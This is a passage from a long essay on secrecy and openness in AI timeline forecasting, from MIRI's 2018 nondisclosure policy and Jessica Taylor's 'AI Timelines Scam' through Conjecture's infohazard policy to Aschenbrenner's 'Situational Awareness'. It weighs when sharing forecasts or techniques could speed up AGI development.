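Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get outside criticism, and show donors that its work deserved their money. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) includes the announcement as reposted on LessWrong, where readers raised other drawbacks. Ben Pace, who helped to run the site, thought the policy was sensible for research but "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building the field. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs had not yet entered the field and would learn from whatever MIRI had put online. A student planning a dissertation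 on how to limit what an AI does feared that he would spend it rediscovering things MIRI already knew, though he thought the policy might do good overall. At OpenAI, the policy director Jack Clark told Axios that the experiment would at least produce data about what such a step leads to.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, who had been a researcher at MIRI in 2017, published "The AI Timelines Scam" in July 2019. The essay opens with an unnamed organisation that believes AGI will probably come within 20 years. The organisation says that many of its reasons are secret because anyone who learned them could build AGI sooner. When Taylor described this to a colleague, he called it "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it. She found his response refreshing and thought he had gone straight to the most likely explanation. In 2021 she recalled that people had discouraged her from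 publishing a forecast of her own.

Readers guessed that she meant MIRI, and one said so on the Effective Altruism Forum. On LessWrong, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity said he couldn't tell whether she meant the institute when she described people who want to build AGI first and discuss strategy in private. He said the description was unfair if she did. Taylor's essay does not make clear whether she meant MIRI. The strategy documents MIRI published in 2017 and 2018 do not include the claim that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, so if the guess was right, someone must have made the claim in private.

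In the essay, Taylor argues more broadly that social pressures push AI forecasts towards early dates. The simplest of these pressures is money, because projects that promise more attract more funding, and AI is worth more to a funder if it will work soon. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his team would simulate a human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project won about €1.3 billion from the European Union, and by the time Taylor wrote, it was widely considered a failure.

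She then writes that the US Air Force lied about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union to get more missiles, and that talk of an "AI gap" with a rival can similarly be used to get resources. As a precedent, she cites Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort begun in 1982 to build AI on a new kind of computer, which cost some $400 million and achieved little. She heard similar claims in conversations about AI risk. People told her that DeepMind or China would soon build AGI carelessly, that "we" must therefore build it first, and that "we" must discuss strategy in private so that the others don't get ideas. Anyone who believes this has reason to ask for resources without explaining why they are needed.

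The Cold War example is weaker than she suggests. One reader noticed that the source she linked describes faulty intelligence and political manipulation, which isn't the same as a lie. Emery-Xu and colleagues, cited above, write that the Air Force really believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. Her argument still holds, and may be stronger, because an organisation that benefits from a mistaken fear has little reason to look for the mistake.

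Her last piece of evidence is how the field treats its critics. AI researchers shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he argued in 1965 that their methods would not produce general intelligence. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus tweeted that a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, now agreed with him that it needed to be extended to reasoning. Researchers answered that everybody knew this, that he should propose an alternative, or that he should raise his criticisms inside the field rather than in the press. Taylor objects most to the demand for an alternative, because if critics have to supply a better route to AGI before anyone will listen, every criticism becomes another story about how AGI might arrive.

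This was the weakest part of the essay, and commenters criticized it. Yann LeCun, one of the researchers Taylor quoted, had said publicly for years that truly intelligent machines were a long way off, so he was hardly protecting a belief in short timelines. Zachary Lipton, another of those researchers, wrote that she had quoted him slightly out of context and that he was more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was. Taylor added a correction and clarified that she meant the critics' norms sustained belief in short timelines, whatever the critics themselves believed.

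### Fraud, bias and silence

Much of the debate was about the word "scam". The blogger Scott Alexander objected that Taylor switched between calling people liars and calling them biased, when nearly everyone is biased. He thought the accusation would make its targets defensive and less likely to reconsider. Taylor replied that Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme that harmed investors, even though nobody can be sure how far he knew he was lying.

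The difference matters a good deal, though, to someone deciding what to believe about AGI. If the unnamed organisation was committing fraud, the secret reasons might not exist. If it was biased, they existed and were probably worse than its staff thought. Or it may have had good reasons and been right to hide them. All three possibilities look the same from outside, and Taylor's essay is little help because the kind of incentives she describes also act on honest people.

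Several readers thought that researchers also had incentives to give long timelines. Those who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, had good reason to sound cautious. One commenter said that long timelines were the dominant view in the field and listed public statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, LeCun and the roboticist Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. Another said that AI researchers are most comfortable saying that AGI is remote but that narrower uses of AI will have profound effects, because this attracts funding without requiring anyone to think about catastrophe. Taylor conceded that mainstream opinion pulled people towards longer timelines, but maintained that there were active pressures towards short ones. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

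Nobody in the exchange measured either pressure, so the argument from incentives can't show whether the average forecast is too early or too late. It does give readers a reason to put less trust in claims by people with a stake in the answer, and more in arguments they can check. Secrecy does the most harm here because it leaves outsiders with only the testimony of an interested party.

Silence can distort the debate in another way. Taylor remarked that she would have written a different essay, or none at all, if she had believed the technical arguments for short timelines. In response to "none at all", one commenter asked readers to suppose that Alice knows how easy it would be to make a biological weapon and won't discuss it in public. Someone who thinks her fears are overblown publishes an article arguing that such weapons are very hard to make and that countermeasures waste money. Alice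 can't rebut it without explaining how to make one, so she doesn't respond. If people whose reasons for expecting AGI soon are dangerous to share behave like Alice, the public debate will contain too few good arguments for short timelines. Readers could wrongly conclude that no such arguments exist and have no way to discover the mistake.

Taylor doubted that anyone in Alice's position would have no way to show it. Alice could argue from history or from hypothetical cases that reveal nothing technical. She could also tell Carol, whom both she and the doubter trust, and Carol could report how dangerous the information is. The MIRI employee pointed out that some reasons for secrecy are themselves awkward to give. For example, a student who hopes to work for a government may not want to announce that she is hiding her opinions. Another commenter, unconnected with MIRI, thought it unfair to make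 Alice choose between spreading dangerous information and losing her reputation. But if outsiders believe everyone who claims to have a dangerous secret, they will believe many people who don't have one.

### Does a strategy give away the science?

Taylor accepted that some technical details should stay secret, but she objected to secrecy about strategy, meaning what people expect to happen and what they plan to do about it. She argued that if the public ought to have better beliefs about these things, public discussion will on the whole do more good than harm, and that anyone who thinks the public should have worse beliefs owes the public an explanation. By "the public" she meant people interested enough to follow the arguments, and she was not calling for mass publicity.

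The MIRI employee replied with an analogy to nuclear weapons. When physicists first suspected that an atomic bomb was possible, open discussion would have had downsides, and he thought secrecy was sensible. Similarly, if he believed AGI was near because technology X and technology Y fitted together well, saying so in public would prompt somebody to combine them. He acknowledged that secrecy would also make him less likely to hear if people had already tried to combine X and Y and failed.

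Another commenter replied that a predicted date for AGI is less likely to be right than physicists' suspicion that a bomb is possible. Predicting how AI will reach human level is extremely hard, he wrote, and safety researchers have no obvious advantage at it over thoughtful people elsewhere in machine learning. The more likely it is that X and Y don't fit together, the less harm there is in mentioning them and the more a researcher gains from being corrected. He also thought people had clearly been right to publish the idea of an AI that improves itself, although this too might have encouraged someone to build one.

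This argument works better for a routine hunch than for the case that worried the MIRI employee. If there is a 5% chance that X and Y lead to AGI, a researcher who publishes the combination will probably cause no harm. But the low probability only reduces the expected harm in proportion, and the unlikely bad outcome could be severe enough to outweigh everything she learns from her critics.

Strategy and technical detail are also harder to separate than Taylor suggested. One reader gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified as a way to save money, though the figures did not add up. In this account, the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans were acting rationally, inferred that the shuttle must have a secret use, and built a copy to be ready when that use came to light. There was apparently no such use, but if there had been, Soviet engineers might well have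 found it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't.

The case shows that a visible plan can point towards a technical fact, but also that outsiders who have to guess the reason for a plan can guess wrong. The Soviet Union copied an expensive machine because it wrongly assumed its rival had a good reason for building it. An AI laboratory that sees a safety organisation hurrying, and hears that the reason is secret, could make the same mistake and look for a shortcut that nobody has found. Refusing to discuss strategy doesn't prevent this, because outsiders can often see the hurry in whom the organisation hires and which projects it drops.

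### Publishing part of the reasoning

The commenter who doubted that safety researchers could foresee the path to AGI also proposed a compromise. An organisation could publish its full probability distribution, state that *Z*% of its reasoning consists of technical views it won't share, and publish the remaining (100 − *Z*)%, such as base rates. He thought there was very little downside to saying which kinds of reasoning had persuaded you. Publishing the rest carries some risk, because readers may use what they learn about AI for capabilities research. He weighed that risk against the harms of having no good public discussion. Without it, safety researchers plan around mistaken forecasts, waste effort rederiving one another's arguments and can't coordinate on shared knowledge, and outsiders take the field less seriously.

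An invented example shows how much this would tell an outsider. In 2019 an organisation announces a 60% chance of AGI by 2039. It publishes its reasoning from trends and base rates, which on its own would support only 30%. It adds that half the weight in its forecast rests on technical views it is withholding. If the forecast is a simple weighted average, anyone can work out what the hidden half must imply:

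60% = (0.5 × hidden) + (0.5 × 30%), so hidden = 90%.

The withheld views must therefore make AGI by 2039 almost certain. The answer depends heavily on the share the organisation states.

| Share of weight on withheld views | Probability those views must imply |
|---|---|
| 80% | 68% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 40% | 105%, which is impossible |

An organisation that claimed a 40% share would have contradicted itself, because its hidden argument would have to raise a probability above 100%. With these figures, any claimed share below about 43% is a mistake or a bluff. The outsider can check this without learning anything technical.

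She can also correct the public half. If she finds an error in the trend analysis and thinks it supports only 10%, the combined forecast drops from 60% to 50%. She can also decide how far to trust the hidden half. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the withheld argument is sound enough to justify the organisation's forecast, and would otherwise fall back on the public 30%. Her own estimate is then a third of 60% plus two-thirds of 30%, or 40%. Someone who trusts the organisation more might arrive at 50%, and the two would know that they disagree about how likely the withheld argument is to be sound.

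She can't tell from the arithmetic whether somebody has already tried the hidden idea and found that it doesn't work. If three organisations each report 60% with half the weight on undisclosed arguments, she also can't tell whether they have three separate arguments or all heard the same one. The share itself is hard to state, because many people don't average their arguments. A forecaster who moved from 30% to 60% after a technical insight has treated that insight as multiplying the odds by 3.5, from 3:7 to 3:2, and may not know what percentage of the reasoning it makes up.

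Above all, an organisation with no secret argument could publish the same figures by picking a share above 43%. Partial disclosure can expose carelessness, but it can't show whether a sound hidden reason exists, and Taylor had started with the suspicion that there was none. Her suggestion about Carol would help here, because a trusted expert who had read the withheld half could confirm that it existed and was a serious argument, and could say whether another organisation had shown her the same one. One commenter doubted that such generally trusted people existed. Taylor replied that it was enough to find someone whom both sides in a particular dispute trusted.

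In 2017, MIRI gave a rough forecast and four of its reasons, and admitted that it had others. But its "medium-to-high probability" of no AGI by 2035 could mean 45% or 80%, and MIRI did not say how much weight the undisclosed reasons carried. Readers therefore could not do any of the calculations above. MIRI could have made them possible by publishing an exact probability and that weight, which would not have shown a rival how to build anything.

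### When a prediction comes true

In 2019, one commenter on the essay expected the public to turn against AI and funding to dry up. Six years later, she wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic impact. She said that people who promoted AI in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that others underrated it, even if "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what was coming. Taylor said she too had underestimated progress, but she stood by her prediction that no AI would improve itself explosively into something of overwhelming power by 2037. She said this was the scenario people around her had in mind in 2017 when they talked of AGI in 20 years. She added that some discussions had been suppressed at the time because they might shorten timelines.

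The unnamed organisation's forecast runs to 2039, and by late 2026 it looked much more reasonable than Taylor had thought. This is modest evidence against her colleague's guess that the forecast was a lie, since someone who claims AGI is near to raise money could still turn out to be right.

The prediction's success is weaker evidence about whether the reasons should have been secret. The organisation might have predicted the date correctly but been wrong about how AGI would be developed. If its hidden argument concerned a technique that never mattered, and AI advanced by training larger models on more data, then secrecy protected nothing and kept critics from pointing out the error. If the argument correctly identified the path to AGI, publishing it might have brought AGI closer by months or years. In that case the prediction's success strengthens the case for secrecy, but it also suggests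 that secrecy did more harm, because a sound argument for short timelines, published in 2019, might have persuaded people to prepare while they had more time.

A failed prediction would be just as hard to interpret. An organisation could have a reasonable argument for a 60% chance of AGI by 2039, and good reasons to keep it secret, and AGI might still not arrive by then.

To judge the decision fairly, someone would need to read the withheld reasons and consider how plausible they seemed at the time, who could have used them, and how soon others would have found them anyway. In 2018, Soares listed this last possibility, independent rediscovery, among the drawbacks of waiting to publish. In 2023, MIRI changed its strategy and began pressing governments for an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, a goal that depends on persuading people who have never seen its private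 research.

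## From restricted drafts to open argument, 2020–2023

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shared a long draft report on when transformative AI would arrive. The term means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Anyone could open the draft in an online folder, but she asked readers not to spread it "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter.

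The report estimates how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using the human brain as one guide, and when somebody could afford it. Its median estimate was around 2050, too late to count as a short timeline. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

Cotra gave two reasons for her request. The draft might well contain errors, since she had written most of it before July, had not yet incorporated all the feedback, and considered many of the numbers unsettled. Its conclusions were also not yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view", but a chart shared without the text could easily make them look as if they were.

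Neither reason implies that a correct forecast would be dangerous. Cotra shared her whole quantitative model, written in Python, along with a tool for comparing other people's estimates of its inputs, and asked people to hold back only the pictures. If she had worried about helping someone build AGI, she would have restricted different parts of the work, since a rival laboratory could learn far more from the model than from the pictures. Her reasons would also lapse once she had corrected the errors and the foundation had settled its view, while a concern about dangerous information would remain.

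She wanted criticism, and it may have influenced her. She attributed her later change of mind mostly to thinking more and talking with people, and much less to events in the world. One sceptical reader found it suspicious that her views had moved in the same direction as the general mood around her. Outsiders can't easily tell whether her colleagues had found mistakes or had just made an earlier date feel more normal.

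### When the argument is also the recipe

Cotra's method assumes that enough computation, used in roughly familiar ways, would eventually produce transformative AI. This assumption is close to the scaling hypothesis, which holds that larger models trained on more data with more computing power will keep getting more capable, even without a major new idea.

The best-known evidence came from OpenAI in January 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues published "scaling laws" for language models. These models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and a number called the loss measures how badly they do it. Kaplan and colleagues found that if developers balance model size and data well, the loss falls with computing power *C* roughly as

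loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89, and a thousand times multiplies it by about 0.71. The gains are small for the money but steady, so a laboratory can estimate what a larger model will achieve before paying for it. That spring OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, that could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

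*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that clear scaling laws exist only for the link between a model's size, the amount of training data of a fixed kind, and its loss on that kind of data. The industry now also uses "scaling" for other methods, including better data, training by trial and error, and letting a model reason for longer before it answers. These have worked too. Forecasters cannot get a date for AGI from a law about loss alone. They also have to estimate how low the loss must go before a model can do a researcher's job, and in 2020 nobody knew.

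Anyone who accepted the scaling hypothesis had a timeline argument, because they could project spending and chip prices to estimate when models would reach a given size. They also had instructions for building AGI, which were to spend more on the existing method. A rival of Ruth, the invented forecaster with a neglected memory method, would need to be told which paper to read, but the scaling papers were already famous, so a rival only had to believe them.

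After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, one advocate of AI safety wrote that few companies had taken the scaling hypothesis seriously before then. The advocate called the hypothesis a "Thielian secret", after Peter Thiel's phrase for an important truth that hardly anyone accepts. By the advocate's account, Meta took it seriously only after ChatGPT, and DeepMind had expected to need fundamental advances. Before ChatGPT, the advocate had thought it unethical to do anything that might convince more people of scaling, and had urged others not to work on AI at all. Once the secret seemed to be out, the advocate gave up that position and began to favour working on AI projects.

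This account of what the companies believed is second-hand. If it is right, scaling was an attention hazard for almost three years after publication, because the harm came from rich companies noticing it. But the account also suggests that essays were a weak way to get their attention, since public arguments for scaling had been available all that time and only a product changed Meta's mind.

### "The horse has left the barn"

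In October 2021 Jessica Taylor published a memoir, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, about her time as a researcher at MIRI and around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a related organisation that ran reasoning workshops. She recalls an AI conference at Asilomar in early 2017 where another attendee joked about a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AGI would come in 5 to 15 years, and the leaders of both organisations moved their forecasts earlier too.

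According to Taylor, MIRI then told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, since someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor doubted that AGI was near. She says people put a lot of effort into changing her mind and told her she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. They also discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, arguing that a real conversation about the subject among rationalists, as members of this community call themselves, would make AI come sooner.

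The post would not have given instructions for building AGI. By Taylor's description, it would have resembled forecasting work she later published, and she invites readers to judge for themselves how dangerous that work is. She also thought AGI was probably further off than her colleagues did. They worried about the discussion the post might start, but a rule against discussion silences people who would argue for late dates as well as those who would argue for early ones. At MIRI, it protected the leadership's short timelines from a colleague who disagreed. Taylor says she also felt unable to discuss the silencing itself, and that being told a blog post might destroy the world added to her fear that her own thoughts could do so.

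In a comment on the memoir, a reader asked whether anyone really believed this argument and wanted to defend it. The reader thought that discussion of timelines among people worried about AI was very unlikely to noticeably affect when AGI arrived, and that it could help them a lot to reason about their own problem.

One commenter guessed that public discussion of short timelines had done more good than harm, but allowed that it would not be crazy to conclude the opposite. The commenter thought the discussion had "some effect on the scaling laws research", which then somewhat influenced OpenAI's decision to scale its models aggressively, and that this had sped up progress "by a decent amount". The commenter also believed that many important people in AI read LessWrong and that the community lived very close to some of the best laboratories.

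This claim has two links, and the evidence for them is very uneven. The people who did the work have confirmed the second, that the research fed into OpenAI's scaling. Several of the scaling-law researchers later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and by that company's account they worked out the laws in 2019 and then led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results".

The commenter gave no example of a person or project to show that talk about timelines led to the research. Anthropic describes the opposite order, saying that many of its founders have thought very rapid progress likely *since* the discovery of scaling laws. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 paper and now heads Anthropic, has traced his belief in scaling to work on speech recognition at Baidu in 2014, where larger networks with more data kept improving. Other researchers at Baidu published similar laws in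 2017. None of this rules out an influence, because people rarely list every conversation that made a project seem worth doing, and the commenter may have known some of them. But the researchers had seen the pattern in their own experiments, which seems reason enough to study it.

Another commenter thought the worry made sense for someone writing in 2017 but no longer did in 2021, saying, "The horse has left the barn." Some others disagreed. One replied that there could be more than one horse, since most AI companies were still not betting on scaling and more of them could start doing so.

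The most useful contribution separated two statements. "Timelines are short" seemed harmless on a forum. "Timelines are short because the path to AGI is X" could be a problem in two situations:

- X is an obscure line of research;
- X is well known but not widely accepted, and the post contains new evidence or good new arguments for it.

Otherwise, this commenter saw no problem, because a company head who had not been persuaded by GPT-2, GPT-3 and everything written about them was very unlikely to be persuaded by one more forum post. The commenter later added an exception for a famous AI researcher or a politician who announces in a prominent article that a focused project could build AGI today. Such a person might contribute to a worldwide sprint even without naming any X.

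Cotra's report is a harder case under this test than her own request suggests. It contained no obscure method, but it offered new quantitative arguments that computing power was the main obstacle to transformative AI, a view most companies had yet to accept. Its median of 2050 may have made it less exciting to investors, but a reader who thought Cotra had overestimated the computation required could use the same model to get a much earlier date.

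One objection to the distinction was that anyone who says AGI is near because of X must know the path to AGI very precisely, which is implausible unless the path is so easy that others will soon find it too. The secret is therefore probably either wrong or not worth keeping. The scaling hypothesis is a counterexample. Its advocates needed only one broad claim about what would keep working, and most companies apparently overlooked that claim for years.

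The thread also included one concrete example of an idea someone had kept quiet. Around 2014, a commenter thought of putting spectrograms (images of a sound's frequencies) straight into image software to transfer musical styles, as others transferred a painter's style. The first similar paper the commenter knew of appeared in 2018. A post in 2014 might have brought it forward, but the commenter could think of several reasons why it might not have. Companies with large music libraries had little wish to upset musicians, the idea may have been a poor one, and perhaps nobody would have acted on it just from reading it. Since the commenter couldn't tell whether silence had delayed a music paper, nobody is likely to measure how a forum affected the arrival of AGI.

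### Rules for deciding what to share

Safety researchers who worked with large models routinely had to make such decisions. One of them, Vanessa Kosoy, called for a policy on AI information hazards in September 2020. In July 2022 Conjecture, a young AI safety company, published the policy its staff used, *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022).

The policy sorts projects into three levels. Staff may discuss secret projects only with people on a written list, private projects only with named groups, and public projects with anyone. Connor Leahy, the company's head, is the coordinator and knows about every secret and private project. Any new project that could conceivably improve AI's capabilities is secret by default. Staff who deliberately leak information are dismissed, including senior managers.

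Conjecture justifies the lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. At 99% each, it is only 74%.

The policy's examples apply the idea of an attention hazard broadly. Code or a new technique for training networks faster is presumed dangerous. So is telling outsiders that Conjecture has used, or is interested in using, a technique already in the literature. A company that follows this rule can't explain publicly why it chose one published method over another.

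But nothing on the list forbids a forecast. Conjecture publicly remarked in the same document that "We are not many years off from AGI," while threatening to fire staff who revealed a training trick. It also meant to be open about its secrecy. Employees who are asked a direct question are supposed to say that they are following a secrecy policy and explain why, and the company published the policy partly so that others could shame it for breaking its own rules. By contrast, Taylor complained that at MIRI she couldn't even discuss which topics were off limits.

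The main weakness of Conjecture's policy is its rule for making projects public. Every member of a private project has to agree, and then a strong majority of trusted outsiders. This guards against the unilateralist's curse but makes it more likely that one mistaken veto will keep useful work private. Conjecture accepted such errors because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. That is reasonable for a training method that works, but very restrictive for the much larger number of ideas that don't.

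Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who had commented on Conjecture's draft, preferred to decide case by case, publishing only when he thought it would do more good than harm. He found this stressful and expected never to know whether he had decided rightly, but he thought it far better than a blanket rule for or against publishing. He considered who was speaking and to whom, as well as the idea itself. He thought that someone had probably already proposed whatever breakthrough would lead to AGI and been ignored, so a stranger who named it on a forum would give away very little. A respected researcher who said the same thing and included a demonstration could give away more.

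Byrnes did think silence was clearly right in one kind of case, where a researcher has an idea that anyone building AGI will need and will sooner or later find. Others objected that safety researchers need the idea too, because they can't solve an engineering problem they aren't allowed to discuss. Byrnes answered that they can wait until somebody else publishes it and meanwhile do the plentiful safety work that doesn't depend on it.

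Whether he is right depends on whether the lack of X is holding AGI back. In the table's example, other laboratories will publish X in three years, and safety researchers need four years with X to develop Y, a method for controlling AGI. The table compares a world in which AGI arrives five years after X becomes public with one in which computing power is the obstacle and AGI arrives in year 8 regardless of when X is published.

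| What holds AGI back | Decision | Y is ready | AGI arrives | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Publish now | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |
| X | Wait | Year 7 | Year 8 | 1 year |
| Computing power | Publish now | Year 4 | Year 8 | 4 years |
| Computing power | Wait | Year 7 | Year 8 | 1 year |

If X is the obstacle, waiting does no harm on Y and gives everyone three more years for other precautions, but if computing power is the obstacle, waiting loses three years of preparation. Anyone who believed the scaling hypothesis should therefore have worried less about leaking clever ideas and more about leaking the hypothesis itself.

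Critics thought researchers overrated their own importance. One objected that talk of information hazards encourages a "great man" picture of science, when individuals or small groups rarely solve a field's problems alone. Another argued that most people would do more good if they stopped asking whether their work might bring AGI closer and asked only how to reduce the risk. This critic thought fear makes people believe in vague harms, such as a paper that speeds up the whole field, and doubt equally vague benefits. Byrnes replied that some actions bring AGI much closer for almost no benefit, and that people who never ask the question won't notice which ones. He seems right, although his reply doesn't help estimate the size of the effect.

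In July 2023 Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, argued for sharing much more information about what existing language models can and can't do, especially when people turn them into agents that carry out tasks. Conjecture had consulted him on its policy and was considering him as one of its trusted outsiders. He favoured publishing test tasks, results and discussion of the models' strengths and weaknesses, even if this might attract investment. He would also accept revealing small improvements in how to build agents if testers could not easily separate them from the results.

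He argued in part that this knowledge helps people understand and manage the risk more than it helps them build AI. He also doubted that faster progress on these agents would be so bad. They do much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can read, so they may be safer than AI built in other ways with the same abilities. If everyone neglects agents now, someone may later combine much stronger models with much better agent designs, and abilities would then jump suddenly instead of growing gradually where people can watch them.

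Christiano's argument is strongest for tests of models already on the market. A company can find out whether its own model can complete a day's programming task without a safety researcher's help, but a legislator usually can't. The argument applies much less well to unpublished training methods, the main thing Conjecture wanted to protect. It would also be weaker if the most capable systems stopped reasoning in language that people can follow.

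### Taking the warning to the public

By 2023 the discussion of AI risk had reached a wider audience. In March, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

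Neither text gave a date for AGI, but many people assumed one anyway. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum reported that colleagues outside the field had often come away believing AGI was close. The news conveyed great urgency, and some prominent scientists did name dates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said 5 to 20 years, sometimes without caveats. The writer thought AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than 10 years away, and suspected that most AI researchers still did not see the danger as serious and imminent.

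The writer feared crying wolf. If no catastrophe was in sight by 2028, the alarm of 2023 might look silly, and politicians who had risked their reputations on it would be embarrassed. The real danger might be just beginning then, with nobody willing to listen a second time. The writer did not think the publicity had been a mistake, but proposed saying clearly that the date was unknown and quite possibly more than a decade away, and that some choices could not wait until then.

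One reader replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would conclude that the warnings had been foolish. The writer called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader was less hopeful, arguing that if AI was impressive, useful and apparently harmless, people might decide that the "doomers" had tried to hold back something wonderful. Rapid progress protects the reputation of someone who said that AI would soon be powerful, but not of someone who said that it would soon be deadly. If a person gives a short timeline and a warning of catastrophe together, the public may remember them as one prediction.

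MIRI, which had kept most of its research private by default since 2018, decided to speak to a much wider audience. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted its communications to help persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If they would not do that yet, they should at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

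Bourgon's first reason is the failure of the alternative, the research push MIRI began in 2017. In December 2020 Soares had written that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The 2018 policy had kept this work private. Its failure doesn't prove that publication would have been safe, since an idea that doesn't help control AI can still make it more powerful. But MIRI had accepted the drawbacks of secrecy partly so that a small team could make progress undisturbed, and its leaders judged that the team had not made enough.

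The other reasons came from events in 2023. Some of the staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive, and the public reaction better, than they had expected. Yudkowsky's March article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than MIRI's other options.

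The announcement's forecast was much clearer than MIRI's 2017 forecast of a "medium-to-high probability". It reported a poll of most of the institute's researchers in autumn 2023, which used the definition of AGI from a public forecasting site. Their median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. These figures don't show how likely each researcher thought it was that AGI would arrive within, say, three years.

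Some people inside and outside MIRI doubted the new plan. One staff member thought that MIRI was still best at research, and that technical arguments aimed at laboratories and government scientists would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical work. Another observer worried that MIRI's publicity would speed up AI development, as its earlier warnings arguably had.

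A reader asked why an organisation that needed to convince governments published its main views on LessWrong instead of in journals. The reply was that journals are slow and that forum posts reach decision-makers "surprisingly often". Someone objected that errors would reach them too, since no expert has to approve a post first. The people who run AI laboratories can also read these posts. If forum posts do reach decision-makers that often, it is harder to argue, as Taylor's reader had in 2021, that discussing timelines there has no noticeable effect on AI development.

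## The "Situational Awareness" essay and its critics, 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any person. In June 2024 he published a 165-page series of essays. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted superintelligence before the end of the decade. He thought the United States had to get there well ahead of China, which was nearly the opposite of the advice from MIRI, which had set out five months earlier to persuade governments to halt. He also wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was coming.

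Aschenbrenner used "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected such a system to be able to do almost any job that people can do remotely.

### A public date and a plea for secrecy

Aschenbrenner's forecast extends public trends, which he measures in orders of magnitude, or "OOMs", each a tenfold increase. He estimates that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by about half an OOM a year, and that better algorithms were worth another half. At these rates, the total increase from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, to the end of 2027 would be about five OOMs, or 100,000-fold. He says a similar increase separated GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-school student. He thinks another increase of that size could produce something like a colleague with a doctorate.

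Aschenbrenner's confidence varies across the essay. He writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", but also that the error bars are large and that progress could stall if companies run out of good training data. In an addendum he accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the median year for AGI, and insists only that the single most likely year should be in the late 2020s. If the rapid growth in spending doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, he expects slow progress for a long time afterwards. Ruth's table has the same lopsided shape, but Aschenbrenner described his distribution in words instead of probabilities, and most readers would remember the 2027 date.

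Aschenbrenner also disclosed roughly how he thought models would become useful colleagues. Developers would teach them to absorb a company's documents as a new employee does, to reason for the equivalent of weeks instead of minutes, and to operate a computer. He said the whole essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, and he noted that people were already working on longer reasoning. The leading laboratories probably learned little from this, but a company or government that had not been paying attention could have learned which research to pursue.

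Yet he wanted AI companies to reveal much less than they did. He thought they should protect two things:

- their model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, because a thief who copies the file has the model;
- their algorithmic secrets, which he thought could soon be worth as much to China as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and which an insider could pass on in an hour's call.

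Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the key AGI breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. He wanted background checks, data centres cut off from the internet, and researchers working in rooms built for classified material.

Aschenbrenner's historical model is the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. The following year a German physicist measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this error doomed the project, although historians still argue about how much it mattered.

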